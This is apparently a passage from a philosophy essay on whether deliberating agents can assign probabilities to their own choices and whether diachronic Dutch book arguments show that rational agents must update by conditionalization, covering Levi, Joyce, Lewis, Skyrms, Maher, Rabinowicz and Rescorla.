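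Gaifman breaks the circle with a rule that your reasons for choosing an option can't refer to your choosing it. Eve can judge Cassandra's warning by Cassandra's past record, but not by the choice Eve is now making. So she ignores the second prediction and refuses the loan. An estimate of how likely you are to choose an option refers to your choosing it, so it can't be one of your reasons either. Gaifman adds that act probabilities are harmless as long as they don't affect the deliberation, which is close to what Levi said in 2007.

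Gaifman's approach also suggests an answer to one of Hájek's examples, in which someone is choosing between two jobs when one university raises its offer by $10,000. It seems natural to say that this person is now more likely to accept that offer, even though they haven't finished deliberating. Gaifman suggests that people who estimate the chances of their own pending decision treat it as if they had left it to a partner who acts on feeling and whose habits they know well. This works for someone waiting to see how they will feel, but it is less convincing for someone still weighing the salary against everything else.

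### Predicting and intending

In his 2002 reply to Levi, Joyce argued that beliefs about your own acts are part of being an agent. To see an act as up to you, you must believe that deciding on it will bring it about. He also argued that you come to a decision by growing more confident that you will make it. A belief about your own decision can be self-fulfilling, so the more strongly you hold it, the more evidence you have for it. With most other beliefs, growing more confident merely because you liked what you believed would be wishful thinking.

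Liu and Price argue that Joyce's view is much closer to Levi's than Joyce thinks. Joyce describes a belief about what you will decide, but Levi would call this forming an intention. Levi denied that people who are deliberating can predict their choice from earlier evidence, as an observer would, but he never denied that they form intentions. Joyce himself wrote in 2007 that a deliberating agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do". Liu and Price conclude that the two disagree mainly about the words "belief" and "prediction".

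They trace this common ground to a feature of self-knowledge that the philosopher Richard Moran described. When asked whether you believe that it is raining, you think about the weather, not your own mind. Likewise, when asked what you are going to do, you usually answer by considering what would be best to do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper, draws a similar line between asking whether you will lose and asking whether to lose. Settling either question gives you a view of your future, but only settling the second gives you an intention, which rests on your reasons for acting. Katia Vavova, replying to Hájek, states the crowding-out thesis as a limit on evidence. On her version, while you deliberate, it isn't rational to take account of predictions about what you are likely to do. This is easier to defend than the strong thesis, because you can have a probability and still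 ignore it.

Even the limit on evidence may have exceptions. In 2002, Joyce wrote that it is always a fallacy to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it, or because you are unlikely to. Amanda Askell's blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, a rebel who enjoys defying predictions, including his own. If Bob has predicted that he will stay at home, that seems a good reason for him to go out. Liu and Price would say that his reason is the fact that he made the prediction earlier, and that he no longer relies on it as he chooses.

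The example of King Alfred is a better test of whether Joyce and Levi agree. Joyce requires you to consider how likely you are to shoot, because that bears on whether you would miss. Liu and Price reply that in such step-by-step models, each new estimate comes after you have partly formed an intention, so it reflects how far you have already decided. Levi's strong thesis is stricter. Someone who has partly decided to shoot is still deliberating, so under this thesis they should assign no probability to shooting.

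## Must a rational agent commit in advance to a rule for changing beliefs?

Suppose a geologist thinks that a survey has a 1/5 chance of finding a promising rock formation, and that if it does, there is a 3/4 chance of oil. The next day, the survey finds the formation. Conditionalization requires her to raise her probability for oil to 3/4. Levi agreed that her opinions before the survey have to fit together in this way, but denied that they oblige her to adopt 3/4 afterwards.

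### A commitment without a promise

In Levi's account, an agent's probabilities depend on her full beliefs and her *confirmational commitment*, which is her present view of which credal probabilities would go with each possible body of full belief. The geologist's commitment covers what she knows now, what she would know after either survey result, and what she would be left with if she gave up something she now believes. Her probabilities can't coherently change unless her full beliefs or her commitment change. Levi developed this account in 1974 and in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), before "The Demons of Decision".

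Let A be the proposition that there is oil and E the proposition that the survey finds the formation. The geologist gives E a probability of 1/5 and "A and E" a probability of 3/20, so her probability for A given E is 3/4. Levi's principle of *confirmational conditionalization* therefore requires that her commitment pair learning E with a probability of 3/4 for A. But the principle applies to the commitment she holds at one time, and Levi explained in *Degrees of Belief* (2005) that it doesn't alone settle how her probabilities should change from one day to the next.

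The usual rule for updating also requires that she keep the same commitment after the survey. Suppose she instead reviews her reasoning and decides that she had trusted this kind of survey too much. On her new commitment, someone who knew only what she knew yesterday should have given "A and E" a probability of 1/10 and E a probability of 1/5, as before. The probability of A given E is then 1/2, so she now gives A a probability of 1/2. Both her old and new commitments obey confirmational conditionalization, but she has not updated by conditionalizing.

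Levi thought that people need a good reason to change their confirmational commitment, just as they need a reason to doubt a full belief, and he called this default "confirmational inertia". He rejected confirmational tenacity, which requires people to keep their commitment whatever happens. Carnap and Keynes had hoped that logic would pick out one commitment for everybody, in which case nobody would have grounds to revise it. Even the keenest supporters of that project seem to have conceded that it fails. De Finetti and Savage let people choose their own starting probabilities. But Levi argued in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002) that if logic doesn't require your starting point, you should be able to regret it.

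Levi also thought that the geologist shouldn't jump straight from 3/4 to 1/2, because that would assume the answer to the question she has raised. She should first treat every probability in that range as permissible, and then look for reasons to narrow it. His theory doesn't fully explain what counts as a good reason. He said it depends on the problem being investigated, but admitted that an appeal to context "can be the refuge of the philosophical scoundrel". Without a fuller answer, it is hard to distinguish justified revision from changing your mind at will.

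### Lewis's bookmaker

The philosopher David Lewis devised the best-known argument for a fixed rule. According to Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022), Lewis proved the result in 1972, Paul Teller published it with Lewis's permission in 1973, and Lewis published his own version only in 1999.

Suppose the geologist has the probabilities above but already plans to hold 1/2 for A if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if E is true. The other is a conditional bet on A given E, which costs $15 and pays $20, with the price refunded if E is false. If E turns out true, the bookmaker returns and offers to buy from her, for $10, a bet that pays $20 if A is true. The prices match her probabilities at the time, which are 1/5, 3/4 and 1/2. The figures come from Rabinowicz, who uses them for a related principle,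 and they work equally well here.

| What happens | Bet on E, bought for $1 | Conditional bet on A, bought for $15 | Bet on A, sold for $10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A are true | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| E is true, A is false | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| E is false | −$1 | refunded | no sale | −$1 |

If E is true, the geologist has in effect bought a ticket on A for $15 and sold it back for $10. The bet on E makes up $4 of that $5 loss. If E is false, she loses only the $1 she paid for the bet on E.

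The trap works only if the bookmaker knows today which way she will depart from conditionalization. If she planned to hold 9/10 instead of 1/2, the bookmaker would have to buy the conditional bet from her now and sell her a bet on A later.

In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow explains why this foreknowledge matters. Someone who gives a proposition a probability of 0.6 might pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is true. New evidence then lowers the probability to 0.4, and they pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the proposition is false. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1. But they may have been rational throughout, because the evidence could have raised the probability instead, and no bookmaker could have known in advance that they would lose money.

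The same is true of a geologist who planned to hold a probability of 3/4 and revised her commitment only after the survey. She might lose money by the change, but the bookmaker couldn't have arranged the loss beforehand. Lewis's proof applies to an agent's present betting rates together with a settled plan for changing them. Gallow notes that someone who will choose new probabilities at random can't be trapped either. Random updating is not a good way to reason, so the argument needs a separate premise that ideally rational agents follow a rule. Levi rejected that premise. Skyrms defended Lewis's proof but agreed with Levi that it does not show that people must have an updating rule.

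The proof also assumes that the things you might learn exclude one another. If they overlap, as Gallow points out, a bookmaker can exploit people who do conditionalize. In the Monty Hall game, a prize is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, will name one of the other doors as empty. If you conditionalize only on "door 2 is empty", your probability for door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and "door 3 is empty" has the same effect. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket from you for $2 beforehand, worth $6 if the prize is behind door 1, and sell it back to you for $3 afterwards, so you are certain to lose $1.

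You can avoid this by conditionalizing on what the host said, since the host names only one door. Lewis believed that an ideally rational agent's possible evidence always consists of mutually exclusive alternatives, as the host's possible statements do. If he was wrong, conditionalizing on what you learn can expose you to a sure loss.

### Seeing the loss coming

The geologist knows her own plan. If she also knows the bookmaker's, she can work out that buying the first two bets will cost her $1, so she should refuse them. Maher developed this objection from Levi's essay.

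In Maher's own example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. There is an even chance that you will have ten drinks tonight. This afternoon, a bookmaker offers you a bet that wins 2 if you get drunk and can't drive safely, loses 2 if you get drunk and can, and loses 1 if you don't get drunk. On its own, the bet has an expected value of ½ × 2 − ½ × 1, or ½. But if you get drunk, the bookmaker will offer another bet, which wins 1 if you can drive safely and loses 3 if you can't. You will gladly accept it, and your total will be −1 whatever happens. So the afternoon bet is worth −1, and you should decline it.

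You can decline a bet without having misstated your probabilities. Maher compares the later bet to a tax. You might think rain is 50% likely and still refuse an even-odds bet on it if you had to pay tax on your winnings and couldn't deduct your losses.

He also thinks it can be rational to do something that you know will make you violate conditionalization. Take his coin toss again, where a correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2. You think there is a 90% chance that a man called Persi knows how the coin will land, but if you talk to him you will become certain of whatever he tells you. Talking to him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents. If you don't talk to him, you won't bet and will make nothing. So you should talk to him, even though you will end up more confident than the evidence justifies.

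This is a reason to tolerate a departure from the rule, but not to prefer one. Someone who talked to Persi and conditionalized would make the same bet and expect the same 70 cents. Maher himself proves that departing from conditionalization never gives a higher expected value if other things are equal. Among other conditions, this requires that you could learn as much without departing and that nobody rewards you for the new belief.

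### A bookmaker who comes back

Skyrms asked why the bookmaker should go home if the agent refuses the first bets. Suppose the bookmaker is persistent, and will offer $10 for the bet on A whenever E is true, whatever happened earlier. The geologist knows that she will accept, because by then she will think that A has a probability of 1/2. At her present probabilities, the ticket she will be selling is worth 3/4 × $20, or $15. So refusing today leaves her with an expected value of

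1/5 × ($10 − $15) = −$1

She expects to lose as much by refusing the early bets as by buying them, but refusing leaves her with a gamble. She breaks even if E is false, gains $10 if E is true and A is false, and loses $10 if both are true.

If the bookmaker adds a 10-cent premium to every transaction, buying both early bets improves her prospects by 20 cents. She buys them and still loses at least 70 cents in every case. She foresees the loss but accepts it because refusing looks worse. Rabinowicz notes that she doesn't have to predict that she will sell the later bet, as long as her choice today won't affect the later offer or her response to it.

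The bookmaker's threat to return is credible too. Skyrms imagines a bookmaker who starts with the agent's probabilities and conditionalizes. After learning E, this bookmaker values the ticket on A at $15 and can buy it for $10, so buying it is a good deal whether or not the agent bought anything earlier.

This defeats the objection in its original form, which relied on early refusal ending the game. As Rabinowicz observes, Teller did not say explicitly in his report of Lewis's argument that the bookmaker would persist, so Levi's objection was fair in 1987.

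### A tax or a mistake?

Levi replied in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002). He granted that with a persistent bookmaker the agent does better to buy the early bets, but denied that this makes her irrational. In a synchronic Dutch book, she could have refused all the bets at once and been better off in every case. In a diachronic one, she can only predict today, not decide, what she will do tomorrow, so refusing all the bets is not one of her options.

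Today she can either buy the early bets or refuse them, and refusing is not better in every case. If E and A are both true, she loses $10 by refusing and $1 by buying. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says of these choices, "Since these are the only two options, where is the beef?"

Levi made the same reply about *money pumps*, which exploit an agent whose preferences go in a circle. Someone who starts with x and prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z will pay a little for each exchange and end up with x again after three payments. An agent who looks ahead can stop after one exchange, but Rabinowicz showed that a trader who keeps repeating refused offers can get all three payments. Levi called the cost a tax on having such preferences, and he thought that being open to taxation is different from choosing an option when a better one is available.

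Whether this works depends on how much control the agent has. If the geologist can instruct a broker today to refuse tomorrow's offer, she should, because doing so guarantees that she loses nothing and lets her keep her plan to hold 1/2. If she has no such control, she hasn't passed up anything that would certainly have been better.

But Skyrms had also considered an agent who chooses an updating rule before the betting begins. Conditionalizing then has an expected value of zero, since she and the bookmaker will always agree on fair prices, while planning to depart from it has a negative expected value. An agent who can choose her rule therefore does have a better option. Levi's natural answer is that someone who can't control tomorrow's choices may not control tomorrow's beliefs either, so her "plan" is only a prediction about herself. This answer defends people who expect to go wrong, like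 Maher's drinker, but it gives little help to someone who deliberately adopts a policy of holding 1/2.

### Deciding one bet at a time

Rabinowicz answers Levi by changing the example. In his version, the agent could decide today on the whole series of bets and would stick to her decision, but she never thinks of doing so and decides on each bet as it is offered. She now has the option of refusing every bet, and whatever happens, she ends up worse off than if she had done so. The agent in a synchronic Dutch book is in the same position, since she too accepts the bets only because she decides on them separately. Rabinowicz therefore holds that the two kinds of argument either both succeed or both fail.

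In his view, both give you only a practical reason to follow the rule, because you can then safely make your decisions one at a time. He thinks this reason is stronger in the diachronic case, since a series of future choices is usually harder to settle than a set of present ones. But he agrees with Levi that avoiding the tax no matter what that required would be unreasonable.

Rabinowicz has shown that the agent's ability to refuse the whole series of bets matters and that the passage of time in itself does not. But his parallel relies on giving her a power of self-control that she lacked in Skyrms's story. Many people can't bind themselves in this way, and Levi's distinction still holds for them. Those who can may blame their loss on not having looked ahead, since they could have refused the bets and still departed from conditionalization.

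### Rescorla on mistaken evidence

In a note to his 2022 paper, Michael Rescorla, a philosopher who has extended Lewis's proof, says that Skyrms "responds convincingly" to the foresight objection. The paper cites Levi's 1987 essay but not Levi's 2002 reply. Rescorla's verdict is reasonable on whether foresight lets the agent escape the loss, but it does not address Levi's later claim that a sure loss is no sign of irrationality if the agent had no better option.

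Rescorla is mainly concerned that people can become certain of something false. If the geologist and the bookmaker both misread the survey, they may be certain of E when it is false. She then loses $1 on the bet on E, gets her $15 back, and sells the bet on A for $10. If there is no oil, she finishes $9 ahead, so Lewis's bets no longer guarantee a loss.

Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* repairs the argument by making the later bet conditional on E as well, and by having the bookmaker offer it regardless of what either party comes to believe. In the geologist's case, the later sale is then cancelled if E is false, so she loses $1 no matter how badly they have misread the survey. The bookmaker still has to know in advance whether her new probability will be too high or too low.

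He argues that no such repair is possible for *Reflection*, a principle that Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984 with a similar Dutch book. Reflection requires your current probability for A, on the supposition that you will later give A probability *r*, to be *r*. Maher's drinker violates it by not trusting the opinion they will have after ten drinks, which seems sensible. Many philosophers have suspected that if diachronic Dutch books can support a principle this implausible, they can't be a good argument for conditionalization either.

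Rescorla replies that van Fraassen's bookmaker has to know exactly what the agent's later probability is, and that people can be wrong even about their own probabilities. He proves that if such mistakes are possible, no set of bets guarantees a loss for an agent who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes, even if the agent violates Reflection. This removes one reason for distrusting Lewis's argument, but Rescorla leaves open whether it succeeds.
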